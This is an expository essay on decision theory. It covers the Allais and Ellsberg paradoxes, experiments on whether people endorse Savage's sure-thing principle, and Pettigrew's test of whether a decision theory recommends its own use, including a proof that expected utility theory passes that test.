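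$$v > 0.10 + 0.89v, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11v > 0.10.$$

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires $0.10 > 0.11v$. These cannot both be true.

Ordinary caution about money does not make choosing Gambles 1 and 4 consistent with the theory. If $v$ is above 10/11, the person values the first million more than forty times as much as each of the next four, on average, and should take Gambles 1 and 3. If $v$ is below 10/11, they should take Gambles 2 and 4.

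The conflict with P2 arises from the last column of the table. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 pays the same as Gamble 2. The choice between Gambles 1 and 2 therefore differs from the choice between Gambles 3 and 4 only in the last column. Within each choice, both gambles pay the same amount in that column, so under P2 it should not affect which one we prefer.

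Allais stated his gambles as probabilities, and turning them into tickets takes an extra assumption. The assumption is that a preference between acts should depend only on how probable each act makes each outcome, which *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls the reduction principle. Someone who rejects this principle might prefer Gamble 4 when each gamble has its own draw, but Gamble 3 when both depend on the same ticket. That person does not violate P2, so a fair test of the axiom has to show people the tickets.

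### Savage changes his mind

Savage at first gave the usual answers to a version with half the prize money. He then set the gambles out by ticket number. If the winning ticket was between 12 and 100, his choice would make no difference. If it was between 1 and 11, he was choosing in both problems between a sure 500,000 dollars and a 10 in 11 chance of 2.5 million. He found that he preferred the sure sum, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, writing that "in reversing my preference between Gambles 3 and 4 I have corrected an error". He compared himself to a man who adds a radio to a new car because the extra cost looks small beside the total, then realises that he would never pay so much for a radio if he already owned the car.

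P2 requires only that the two choices agree. As Pawitan and Lee point out, Savage could also have satisfied it by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He kept Gamble 1 because he preferred the sure sum, and someone with different tastes could have made the opposite correction.

Pawitan and Lee also argue that the usual answers are irrational if a person makes both choices on a single draw. Gambles 1 and 4 together pay 6 million on tickets 2 to 11 and 1 million on every other ticket, and so do Gambles 2 and 3. A person with the usual preferences therefore seems to prefer one pair of gambles to another with identical payoffs.

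But preferences for separate gambles need not add up in this way, even for someone who maximises expected utility. Suppose a woman prefers a sure 10 dollars to a coin toss that pays 21 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. She also prefers a toss that pays 11 dollars on heads and 10 on tails to one that pays nothing on heads and 20 on tails. Both preferences fit a utility function in which extra money matters less as she gets richer. Yet the two options she prefers together pay 21 dollars on heads and 20 on tails, and so do the two she rejects. If the argument from a single draw were sound, she would be irrational too, so it does not show that the Allais choices are irrational.

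### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's gambles have known probabilities, but Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used bets whose probabilities are partly unknown. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball, you again make two separate choices, one between the first two bets and one between the last two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
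|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In each case they prefer the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in what it pays on yellow, and within each pair both bets pay the same on yellow, so these preferences violate P2.

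These preferences also fit no assignment of probabilities. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be a person's probabilities for the three colours. The first preference requires $r > b$. The second requires $b + y > r + y$, and therefore $b > r$. The amount of the prize makes no difference. In the Allais case, we can still suppose that the person has probabilities and combines them with utilities in some other way. In Ellsberg's case, the person's preferences between bets do not even give a consistent ranking of events, because adding yellow to both sides reverses the order of red and black.

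Another of Ellsberg's examples uses two urns with 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they want to draw from the first urn either way. If their bets revealed probabilities, they would have to think both red and black more probable in the first urn than in the second. Seeing a sample of one red and one black ball from the second urn did little to change their answers.

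Every bet has the same best and worst prizes, so these people are not simply avoiding the worst prize. Ellsberg thought they were responding to *ambiguity*, meaning that their information about the chances was scanty, unreliable or conflicting. In the urn with 90 balls, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judged each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, as Γ-Maximin does, would give red 1/3 and black 0. They would give "black or yellow" 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3, and so make the usual choices.

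Pawitan and Lee offer another argument from a single draw. If a person would sell the bet on black for 30 dollars and the bet on red or yellow for 65, a buyer could pay 95 for both and be sure to collect 100. But someone who holds both bets faces no ambiguity and is sure to collect the 100 dollars, so they have no reason to sell the pair for 95.

Ellsberg tried the problems on leading economists and statisticians. Gérard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Others who had felt committed to the axioms thought over their answers and were surprised to find that they wanted to keep them, even though they violated the axioms. Savage, who had corrected his answer to Allais's problem, was in this last group "when last tested by me", Ellsberg wrote,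 adding that he had been reluctant to try him again.

### Do people accept the axiom on reflection?

Because Savage meant P2 mainly as a standard, experimenters have to find out whether people still violate it once they understand it.

In an early attempt, MacCrimmon (1968) held free-form discussions of the axioms with participants, reported in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*. Changes of mind in such discussions are hard to interpret, because people may give way to an experimenter who seems to know the right answer. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, list this problem among the weaknesses of the early experiments, along with small samples and weak or missing rewards.

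In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary prizes. Those who had violated P2 then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's choices. Everyone then chose again, and violating P2 remained the most common pattern.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated this test with 147 people and real money. They printed the gambles as numbered tickets, and the two gambles in each pair gave the same result on tickets 26 to 100. At first, 60 people violated P2, about half of them in Allais's pattern and half in the opposite one. After reading the argument against their choices, 32 of those 60 switched to obeying the axiom, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to violating it. That left 61 violations, 50 of them in Allais's pattern. Some of the first violations were probably careless,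 since many people abandoned them on reflection. The later ones are harder to dismiss, because these people had just considered a reason for them.

What attracts people to Gamble 1 is less clear. In 2021, Elif Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues added a third choice, in which both gambles pay 8 million on tickets 12 to 100. Neither gamble now guarantees a fixed amount, but the one that pays 1 million on tickets 1 to 11 still always pays something. People who had made Allais's choices tended to prefer that gamble. This suggests they wanted to avoid getting nothing, rather than to be certain of the amount.

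Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about the axioms before showing them any gambles. Participants first decided, with money at stake, whether to let various rules choose on their behalf. They then made choices that might break those rules. Finally, they saw each conflict and could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

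Two of the rules are close to P2. *Independence* is von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition, and *branch independence* requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when a part they share is replaced with another shared part. About 83 per cent of participants chose each rule. To check that people were not just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, and only about 15 per cent chose those. Of the people who chose independence, 75 per cent then violated it at least once. A follow-up with 500 people online tested independence again. The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had chosen.

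| Rule and experiment | Number of conflicts | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence, laboratory | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people changed their gambles more often than they gave up either rule, which favours Savage. The last two rows weaken that conclusion, because people who had chosen the opposite of independence, a rule that makes no sense, changed their gambles to match it just as often. Much of the revising may therefore reflect a wish to be consistent with whatever rule they had already picked.

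Nielsen and Rehbeck found that, overall, people correct their gambles more readily to fit sensible rules than senseless ones. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found robust evidence of this for transitivity and one other rule, but not for independence or branch independence. This does not prove that people violate the last two rules deliberately. There were only 22 conflicts over branch independence, and Bayle and colleagues suspect that people may not recognise violations of such complicated rules even when someone points them out.

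In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the senseless rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They also let people reconsider all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the axiom. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for branch independence alone.

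Herweg and colleagues chose gambles that gave people a reason to violate the axioms, such as avoiding regret, so the figure does not measure how often people reject the axioms in ordinary life. Their version of branch independence also applies whenever two lotteries give the shared payoff with equal probability, even if on different tickets, so a person can break it without breaking P2. Even so, the experiments make it hard to claim that everyone who understands P2 will want to obey it.

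### Should a shared result matter?

The main argument for P2 is that only one ticket can win. The taste of a wine may depend on the food served with it, because a diner has both at once. But nobody receives both the result on ticket 1 and the result on ticket 50, so it is hard to see how one could affect the value of the other. If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, it does not matter which gamble you chose, so the choice should depend only on what happens if the winning ticket is between 1 and 11.

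Suppose the draw happens in two stages. A woman chooses Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, then learns that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11. Gamble 3 would now give her a sure million, while Gamble 4 gives her a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million. If she likes certainty, she may wish she had taken Gamble 3, and may even pay to exchange. She could have predicted this before the draw. Her defender can reply that she should make a plan and keep to it, or that she is entitled to care about certainty both before and after the news. Either way, she has to explain why ruling out the other tickets changes how she values the two gambles, when both pay the same on those tickets.

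Allais's side replies that a person chooses a whole gamble, and that some features of a gamble do not belong to any one column. Gamble 1, for example, is certain to pay a prize. Changing the last column to zero removes that certainty, even though it changes both gambles by the same amount. On this view, anyone who insists that a gamble's value must come from its columns taken one at a time is assuming P2 without arguing for it.

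People often explain the preference for Gamble 1 by regret, which can account for Allais's pattern if the person never learns which ticket won. Someone who gets nothing from Gamble 2 knows that Gamble 1 would have paid a million, but someone who gets nothing from Gamble 4 has only a 1 in 90 chance of having missed a million by not taking Gamble 3. If they learn that ticket 1 won, they have the same cause for regret after either gamble, because they missed a million in both cases. Ellsberg observed that someone who compares acts state by state and tries to minimise regret cannot violate P2, because a state in which the acts have the same outcome gives no cause for regret. Such a person violates P1 instead.

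### Writing regret into the consequences

A defender of Savage can accept that regret matters and still keep P2. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing when you never expected much. If so, the ticket 1 column should not show the same "$0" for both Gambles 2 and 4.

Suppose 5 million has a utility of 1 and 1 million has a utility of 0.9. Ordinary disappointment has a utility of 0, and getting nothing after turning down a certain million has a utility of −1.

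| Gamble | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0.9 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.01 × (−1) + 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.891 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 |

The person now maximises expected utility by taking Gambles 1 and 4. P2 does not apply, because Gambles 2 and 4 no longer give the same consequences on tickets 1 to 11.

As with Savage's picnic example, however, the axioms forbid almost nothing if we may redescribe consequences whenever we like. Even the diner who prefers fish to pasta, pasta to soup and soup to fish could satisfy them by saying that fish is a different consequence when soup is also on the menu. Redescribing the consequences in Allais's problem also adds another troublesome constant act, which always leads to "nothing after turning down a certain million", even for someone who was never offered the million.

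Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory that permits Allais's pattern. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she states the difficulty as a dilemma. If we describe consequences as finely as possible and put no limits on their utilities, we can attribute any probabilities to a person, and many different utility functions. If we limit the descriptions enough to prevent this, she argues, we can no longer find utilities that fit every reasonable preference.

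Pettigrew proposed avoiding the problem by treating each consequence together with the act that produces it, and choosing new utilities for these pairs by a fixed formula. The expected value of the new utilities then equals the score that Buchak's theory gives the act. Buchak accepts that this works mathematically but doubts that the new utilities measure anything a person values. In her example, a cautious person faces an act whose consequences have ordinary utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best consequence now has the lowest value. Subtracting 3 from all the ordinary utilities first should make no difference, but the new utilities then become 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst consequence has the lowest value again.

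This objection is strong against redescribing every case by formula, but weaker against the ordinary appeal to regret, since people do feel regret and have reasons to avoid it. A defender of Savage could allow a redescription only when it mentions something that a person may reasonably care about, but would then have to decide what qualifies, which Savage's axioms do not determine. Someone who feels no regret and simply prefers gambles that cannot fail would still violate P2.

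### An argument about what axioms are for

In *A history of the Allais paradox*, Heukelom (2014) traces the original dispute between Allais and Savage to different ideas of what an axiom is. Allais treated every axiom as a factual claim that observation could refute. Savage, like von Neumann, treated axioms as general characterisations, which a few contrary observations do not overturn. Allais could therefore take answers that violated the sure-thing principle as a refutation of it, while Savage could take them as errors.

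The experiments do not settle whether Savage or Allais was right. Some people change their answers after hearing Savage's argument, and others after hearing Allais's. Someone who finds it obvious that shared results are irrelevant will attribute the remaining violations to confusion, while someone who finds it obviously sensible to choose Gambles 1 and 4 will say that P2 is too strict. If a person understands both arguments and still wants those two gambles, a defender of P2 cannot show that she is mistaken without relying on the intuition she rejects.

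## The test: would a decision theory approve of its own use?

One way past the stalemate over Allais's gambles is to consider what a decision theory is for, as Pettigrew does. The theory takes a person's ends as given, whether kind or cruel, and identifies the acts that are rational means to them. People who disagree about P2 might still agree to judge a theory by how well it serves its user's ends.

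### Money pumps and refused bets

The best-known arguments of this kind are *money-pump arguments*, which describe a series of choices that leads a person to a needless loss. The diner described earlier prefers fish to pasta, pasta to soup and soup to fish. When offered soup or pasta, he takes the pasta. He then pays a little to exchange the pasta for fish, and a little more to exchange the fish for soup, which he could have had at the start for nothing.

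A similar argument applies to maximin, which requires you to choose the act whose worst result is best. In *Choosing from a point of view*, the handout for one of his John Locke Lectures at Oxford, Pettigrew (2025) imagines that a tennis player, Paolini, is about to play a match. A bookmaker offers you a bet for £1 that pays £3 if she wins. You can then buy a second bet, also for £1, that pays £3 if she loses. The table shows your gain or loss in pounds.

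| | Paolini wins | Paolini loses |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on her winning | 2 | −1 |
| Bet on her losing | −1 | 2 |
| Both bets | 1 | 1 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

Maximin requires you to refuse each bet when it is offered, because each could lose you £1 and refusing costs nothing. Yet the two bets together guarantee a gain of £1. Maximin would require you to take both if the bookmaker offered them as a package, so missing that gain is a failure by maximin's own standard.

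Nobody who maximises expected utility and values these small sums in proportion to their amount would refuse both bets. If your credence that Paolini will win is $p$, the first bet has an expected gain of $3p - 1$ and the second has an expected gain of $2 - 3p$. These add up to 1, so at least one is positive.

Some philosophers reject arguments about sequences of choices altogether. They treat a person at different times as different decision-makers, and a loss that several decision-makers cause together does not show that any one of them was irrational. Others point out that the argument needs some good, such as money, whose value adds up across bets.

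Pettigrew objects instead that the argument against maximin concerns one special pair of bets, and a theory that works badly in one situation may make up for it in others. It is also easy to design a situation in which a given theory does badly. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) constructs one for every decision theory. The choice is between a transparent box and an opaque one, and the theory's followers take the transparent box and earn less than followers of a rival theory.

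### When a sure loss is worth the price

Pettigrew gives an example in which good performance elsewhere makes up for the loss. Verity thinks Paolini has an even chance of winning. She knows a bookmaker will first offer her the £3 bet on Paolini winning. The second offer is equally likely to be the bet on Paolini losing, as before, or another bet on Paolini winning.

Verity follows a very cautious version of Buchak's risk-weighted theory. To score an act, she starts with its worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the cube of her probability of getting at least that much. A single bet scores $-1 + 3 \times (1/2)^3$, or about −0.63, so she refuses every bet. If the second bet is on Paolini losing, she has passed up a guaranteed pound by refusing both.

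Now suppose she chooses a complete plan before the first offer. She cannot plan to accept the first bet only when the opposite bet will follow, because she won't know yet what the second offer will be. Of the plans that accept any bets, the one with the highest score is to take the first bet, and to take the second only if it is on Paolini losing. This plan gains £1 for certain if the opposite bet comes, but otherwise leaves her with a single bet that gains £2 or loses £1. Its score is

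$$-1 + 2 \times (3/4)^3 + 1 \times (1/4)^3 \approx -0.14.$$

Refusing everything scores 0. By Verity's own standard, it is better to pass up the certain pound than to risk losing money if the opposite bet never comes.

To judge a theory by its results, we therefore have to weigh its performance in some situations against its performance in others. Averaging over every decision problem a person might face would favour expected utility theory from the start, because, as *Self-recommending decision theories* points out, that average is an expected utility in which every problem is equally probable. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) ranks theories by the expected utility of using them. This is a reasonable way to compare versions of expected utility theory, but Verity has no reason to accept it. Pettigrew therefore judges each theory by its own standard.

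### Instructions for a stockbroker

Pettigrew expanded his 2022 blog post into a draft paper in 2023, and he and colleagues published the developed version in *Theory and Decision* in October 2025. One of their examples is a person who leaves instructions for a stockbroker without knowing what will be on offer.

Suppose an investor will be out of reach tomorrow, when her broker must buy either a bond or shares in a company. She has a credence of 0.6 that the shares will rise and 0.75 that their price will be low rather than high. The bond has a utility of 5 whatever happens. Shares bought at the low price have a utility of 10 if they rise and 0 if they fall. At the high price, the utilities are 8 and −2.

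The broker will face one of two decision problems, one for each price. A picking strategy specifies an act for each problem, so the investor has four strategies to choose from. Her choice among them is a higher-order decision problem, which we can set out in an ordinary table.

As with the commuter's policies, each state has two parts, here what the shares do (rise or fall) and which decision problem arises (low price or high). We assume that the price is no evidence about whether the shares will rise, so the credence in each state is the product of the credences in its two parts. A picking strategy's utility in a state is the utility that the act it picks has in that state.

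| Instructions | Low price, rise (0.45) | Low price, fall (0.30) | High price, rise (0.15) | High price, fall (0.10) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy the shares | 10 | 0 | 8 | −2 | 5.5 |
| Buy the shares only at the low price | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| Buy the shares only at the high price | 5 | 5 | 8 | −2 | 4.75 |
| Always buy the bond | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the investor maximises expected utility, she should tell her broker to buy the shares only at the low price, which is also what she would do if she made the purchase herself. The bond has an expected utility of 5, while the shares have 6 at the low price and 4 at the high price. Her theory therefore recommends instructions that follow it, and a short proof shows that this result does not depend on the numbers in the example.

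An investor who followed another theory would use the same table but compare the rows differently. Under maximin, for example, she would look only at the lowest number in each row and tell the broker to buy the bond in either case.

### Degrees of approval

A picking strategy *picks for* a theory if it never picks an act the theory forbids. Often only one strategy meets this condition, but ties can allow several. If the bond had a utility of 4, it would tie with the shares at the high price. "Always buy the shares" and "buy the shares only at the low price" would then both pick for expected utility theory. Both would also have an expected utility of 5.5, the highest of the four strategies, so the theory would permit both.

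In his Locke Lecture, Pettigrew distinguishes three results of the test and explains each in terms of letting someone else choose for you.

| A theory is | if it | so a person who uses the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly self-recommending | permits every picking strategy that picks for it | would let anyone else who uses it choose for them |
| Weakly self-undermining | forbids some of those strategies | would refuse to let some of its other users choose for them |
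| Strongly self-undermining | forbids all of those strategies | would refuse to let any of its users choose for them |

These results can depend on the person's credences about which decision problem will arise. If the investor were certain that the price would be low, choosing instructions would be the same as choosing between the shares and the bond, and a theory could hardly require an option while forbidding the instruction to choose it. A theory can undermine itself only when she is unsure of the price, so it may be self-undermining for one person and not for another.

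The test avoids two of the objections to money pumps. The broker faces only one of the two problems, so nobody has to add up gains from separate bets. The investor also makes only one choice, at one time, so it does not matter whether her later self counts as a different decision-maker.

### A magazine that recommends its rival

When Pettigrew wrote his blog post, he suspected that someone had already had the idea. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis (1971) had asked a similar question about methods of learning from evidence. Such a method determines how confident to be in a hypothesis, given what a person has observed. It also yields estimates of quantities, including the accuracy of methods, its own among them. Lewis called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals.

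Lewis compared the problem to choosing a consumer magazine when the magazines rank one another along with toasters and cars. You can't use their rankings to decide which magazine to trust unless you already trust one of them. But suppose *Consumer Bulletin* rated *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself unacceptable. Then, Lewis wrote, "you could not possibly trust Consumer Bulletin completely thereafter", because trusting it would mean following its advice and switching to the other magazine. He concluded that someone who wants to be accurate can keep trusting a method only if it is immodest.

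The mathematics has a separate history, which Pettigrew traces to I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Peter Brown used a similar argument in 1976 to defend the standard way of updating credences. Mark Schervish in 1989, and Ben Levinstein in 2017, dropped the assumption that the person knows which decision they will face, and instead assigned probabilities to a range of possible decisions. All four took expected utility theory for granted and used it to assess evidence or credences, whereas Pettigrew assesses the theory itself, with the credences taken as given.

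### Could a correct theory forbid its own use?

Pettigrew and colleagues give two arguments against self-undermining theories. The first supposes that a strongly self-undermining theory is correct, meaning that it forbids exactly the acts that are irrational. Choosing a picking strategy is also an act, and the theory forbids every strategy that complies with it. It would then be irrational to choose as the correct theory of rational choice requires, which seems absurd.

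The test assumes that using a theory takes no time, effort or money, and that people never make mistakes in using it. This excludes the familiar reasons why a person might do better not to use a correct theory. It might take too long to apply, or they might apply it wrongly, and a rough rule might work almost as well. A strongly self-undermining theory forbids its own use even under these assumptions.

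The argument still needs a premise that connects single choices with plans. A theory can, without contradiction, require someone to buy the shares at a low price and forbid them to plan on doing so, because the two verdicts concern different choices made with different information. A defender of the theory could reply that a plan may be irrational even if every choice in it is rational. This is possible, but hard to believe when the plan has no effects beyond those of the acts it specifies. The premise is also harder to defend when applied to a weakly self-undermining theory, which permits at least one way of following it.

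### Conflicting advice

The second argument is that a self-undermining theory gives its user conflicting recommendations. An investor with Allais's preferences may favour the riskier of two stocks when she makes the choice herself, but prefer to leave instructions to buy the safer one. Suppose she leaves those instructions and then happens to answer the telephone when the offer comes. Her theory now requires her to buy the risky stock, although it had required her to arrange for the safe one to be bought in this situation. Her desires and her opinion of both companies are the same as before, and she has learned only which decision she faces.

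People sometimes have good reason to prevent themselves from choosing freely. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted or cloud his judgement. The investor expects neither, so she cannot explain her instructions this way.

Another kind of case is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and nothing if they expected you to take both. Causal decision theory, a version of expected utility theory that counts only what an act causes, recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. But if, before the prediction, you could buy a pill that would make you take only the closed box, the same theory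 would recommend buying it at a modest price.

Some writers count this against causal decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls the theory "not self-recommending", a term it credits to Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham, because the theory advises some agents to change how they make decisions if they can. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) says more generally that we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Pettigrew and colleagues think cases like Newcomb's are different, because the pill works by changing the decision problem you later face. The investor's instructions don't affect what the broker will be offered, so the conflict in her case can't be explained this way.

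She could settle the conflict by keeping to her plan. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, among others, have defended this policy, known as *resolute choice*. It gives her a definite answer, but she has to buy the safe stock when her theory, applied to the choice in front of her, forbids it. In effect, she uses the theory once, to choose a plan, and stops using it for the decisions the plan covers.

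Both arguments can begin with a single set of credences about future decisions, so they face the same complaint Pettigrew made against money pumps. Perhaps nobody will ever have the credences that cause the trouble. Pettigrew and colleagues compare this with the reply that someone vulnerable to a Dutch book may never meet a bookmaker who exploits it. Many philosophers answer that the bookmaker only illustrates an inconsistency that is already there. Pettigrew has argued that the mere possibility of a Dutch book does not prove irrationality, so he and his colleagues also look for theories that fail under many natural sets of credences, which is more serious than failing only under carefully chosen ones.

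### A theory for ordinary choices only?

Pettigrew and colleagues say that advocates of these theories present them as completely general. They make this point in reply to a possible defence, that the theory was meant only for ordinary choices, such as which stock to buy, and not for choosing a picking strategy. The theories are also *structural*, meaning that their verdicts depend only on the probabilities and utilities in a problem and the person's attitude to risk, not on what the choice is about.

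For this reason, every choice among picking strategies corresponds to a choice among ordinary gambles. For example, in a lottery with 100 tickets, one gamble might have a utility of 10 if the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 45, 0 if it is 46 to 75, and 5 if it is 76 to 100. This gamble has the same utilities, with the same probabilities, as the instruction to buy the shares only at the low price. We can turn the other three instructions into gambles on the same lottery. A structural theory that ranks the four gambles therefore also ranks the four instructions, whether or not its defenders intended it to.

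The defender can still give up the claim that the theory is structural, but must then explain why two identical tables deserve different verdicts. The defender would also struggle to say which choices count as ordinary. When Savage's cook decides to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if the egg is bad, he is already choosing how to make a later decision. A theory that could not evaluate such plans would be of little use for everyday decisions, or for larger ones such as choosing a career.

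### What a theory can pass without deserving

A theory that permits every act in every decision problem also permits every picking strategy, so it is strongly self-recommending but useless as a guide. In general, the less a theory forbids, the less likely it is to forbid its own use. Passing the test therefore means more for a strict theory than for a lenient one.

A theory can pass the test and still be unreasonable. Maximin recommends its own use in many cases, yet it requires a person to take £1 for certain over a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of £10 trillion and a 1 per cent chance of 99 pence. Pettigrew treats the test as a check on coherence, which can rule out a theory but cannot show that it is correct.

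Lewis took the same view of immodesty. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Stephen Barker, in which a fortune-teller looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "Yes". A more respectable example came from Rudolf Carnap, who had described a family of methods for learning from samples, some more cautious in generalising than others. Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, Lewis proved that for any sample exactly one method in the family is immodest. But if the sample is a single white ball, that method makes a person certain that the next ball will be white too. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty, and thought it more likely that Carnap's measure of accuracy was the wrong one.

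## Why Savage's expected utility theory passes

The expected utility of a picking strategy is the average of the expected utilities of the acts it picks, weighted by how likely each decision problem is to arise. A strategy that picks an act with the highest expected utility in every problem therefore has the highest average. Pettigrew and colleagues use this fact to prove that expected utility theory recommends its own use, whatever credences a person has about which decisions they will face. They also prove that the theory forbids any strategy with a positive probability of departing from its advice.

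### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many decision problems that a person might face. Let $\mu(D)$ be her credence that she will face problem $D$, and let $\sigma(D)$ be the act that strategy $\sigma$ picks from it. As in the investor's table, each column combines a problem with a state $s$, and her credence in that combination is $\mu(D)p(s)$. The expected utility of the strategy is

$$EU(\sigma) = \sum_D \sum_s \mu(D)\,p(s)\,u(\sigma(D)(s)) = \sum_D \mu(D)\,EU(\sigma(D)).$$

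The last expression groups the columns by problem. For the investor's instruction to buy the shares only at the low price, it gives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.75, which matches the table.

Let $\sigma^*$ be a strategy that picks an act with the highest expected utility from every problem, and let $\sigma$ be any other strategy. In each problem $D$, $EU(\sigma^*(D))$ is at least as great as $EU(\sigma(D))$. Multiplying both by the credence $\mu(D)$, which is never negative, and summing over all problems preserves the inequality, so $EU(\sigma^*) \ge EU(\sigma)$. Expected utility theory thus permits every strategy that picks only acts it permits, which makes it strongly self-recommending. Whatever rule a person follows, her picks amount to some strategy, so a user of expected utility theory never expects to do better by using a rival theory.

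Suppose instead that $\sigma$ picks an inferior act in some problem that the person might actually face. Its term for that problem is then smaller than the corresponding term for $\sigma^*$. No other problem can make up the difference, because $\sigma$ never does better than $\sigma^*$ in any of them. The total shortfall is

$$EU(\sigma^*) - EU(\sigma) = \sum_D \mu(D)\,[EU(\sigma^*(D)) - EU(\sigma(D))],$$

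which is zero only if every inferior pick occurs in a problem with probability zero. So the theory permits a strategy exactly when the person is certain that it will not pick an act the theory forbids.

Pettigrew and colleagues extend the result to strategies that leave some choices to chance. The expected utility of a random pick is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the acts it might select. Tossing a coin between two acts that tie for the best therefore has the same expected utility as choosing either one, but giving an inferior act any chance of selection lowers the average.

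The proof assumes act-state independence, and this version also assumes that facing a particular problem is no evidence about the state. It makes no assumption about which problems are likely, so the result holds for every $\mu$.

### Two medicines, or two other treatments

The patient described earlier has a credence of 0.4 in Illness 1 and 0.6 in Illness 2. Suppose she must leave instructions for her doctor because she will be asleep when the treatment begins. There is an even chance that the pharmacy will have both medicines. If it does not, the doctor can give her a mild treatment with a utility of 4 against either illness, or an experimental one with a utility of 10 against Illness 1 and 1 against Illness 2.

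If both medicines are in stock, Medicine 1 has an expected utility of 5.4 and Medicine 2 has 6. If not, the mild treatment has an expected utility of 4 and the experimental treatment has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. A user of expected utility theory would therefore choose Medicine 2 in the first problem and the experimental treatment in the second. The table compares this strategy with the alternatives.

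| Instructions | In stock, Illness 1 (0.2) | In stock, Illness 2 (0.3) | Out of stock, Illness 1 (0.2) | Out of stock, Illness 2 (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 2, or else experimental | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Medicine 2, or else mild | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Medicine 1, or else experimental | 9 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Medicine 1, or else mild | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.7 |

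The instructions that are best on average lead to the worst result in the table if the patient has Illness 1 and the medicines are in stock. A cautious patient might prefer the bottom row, which guarantees at least 3, and the proof gives her no reason to change her mind. It shows only that someone who judges single choices by their average result will judge instructions that way too.

Changing the odds of a shortage does not change which row comes first. In this example, each inferior choice lowers expected utility by 0.6 in the problem where it occurs. If the medicines have a probability $m$ of being in stock, choosing Medicine 1 lowers the expected utility of the instructions by $0.6m$, and choosing the mild treatment lowers it by $0.6(1-m)$. When $m$ is 1, choosing the mild treatment does not lower it at all, because the patient is certain that nobody will have to use that part of her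 instructions. The theory then permits both of the top two rows.

### A bet at an unknown price

A person who maximises expected utility may refuse to let someone else who does the same choose for her, because their credences may differ. If the patient's brother had a credence of 0.5 in Illness 1, he would choose Medicine 1, which has an expected utility of 6 by his credences but only 5.4 by hers.

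Suppose someone will offer you a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if it rains and nothing otherwise. You don't know the price, but you think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Your credence in rain is $p$, so buying the bet at price $t$ has expected utility $p - t$. You should buy at any price below $p$ and refuse at any price above it.

Now suppose you let somebody with credence $q$ decide for you. They will buy whenever the price is below $q$. By your own credences, the expected utility of this strategy is

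$$\int_0^q (p-t)\,dt = pq - \frac{q^2}{2}.$$

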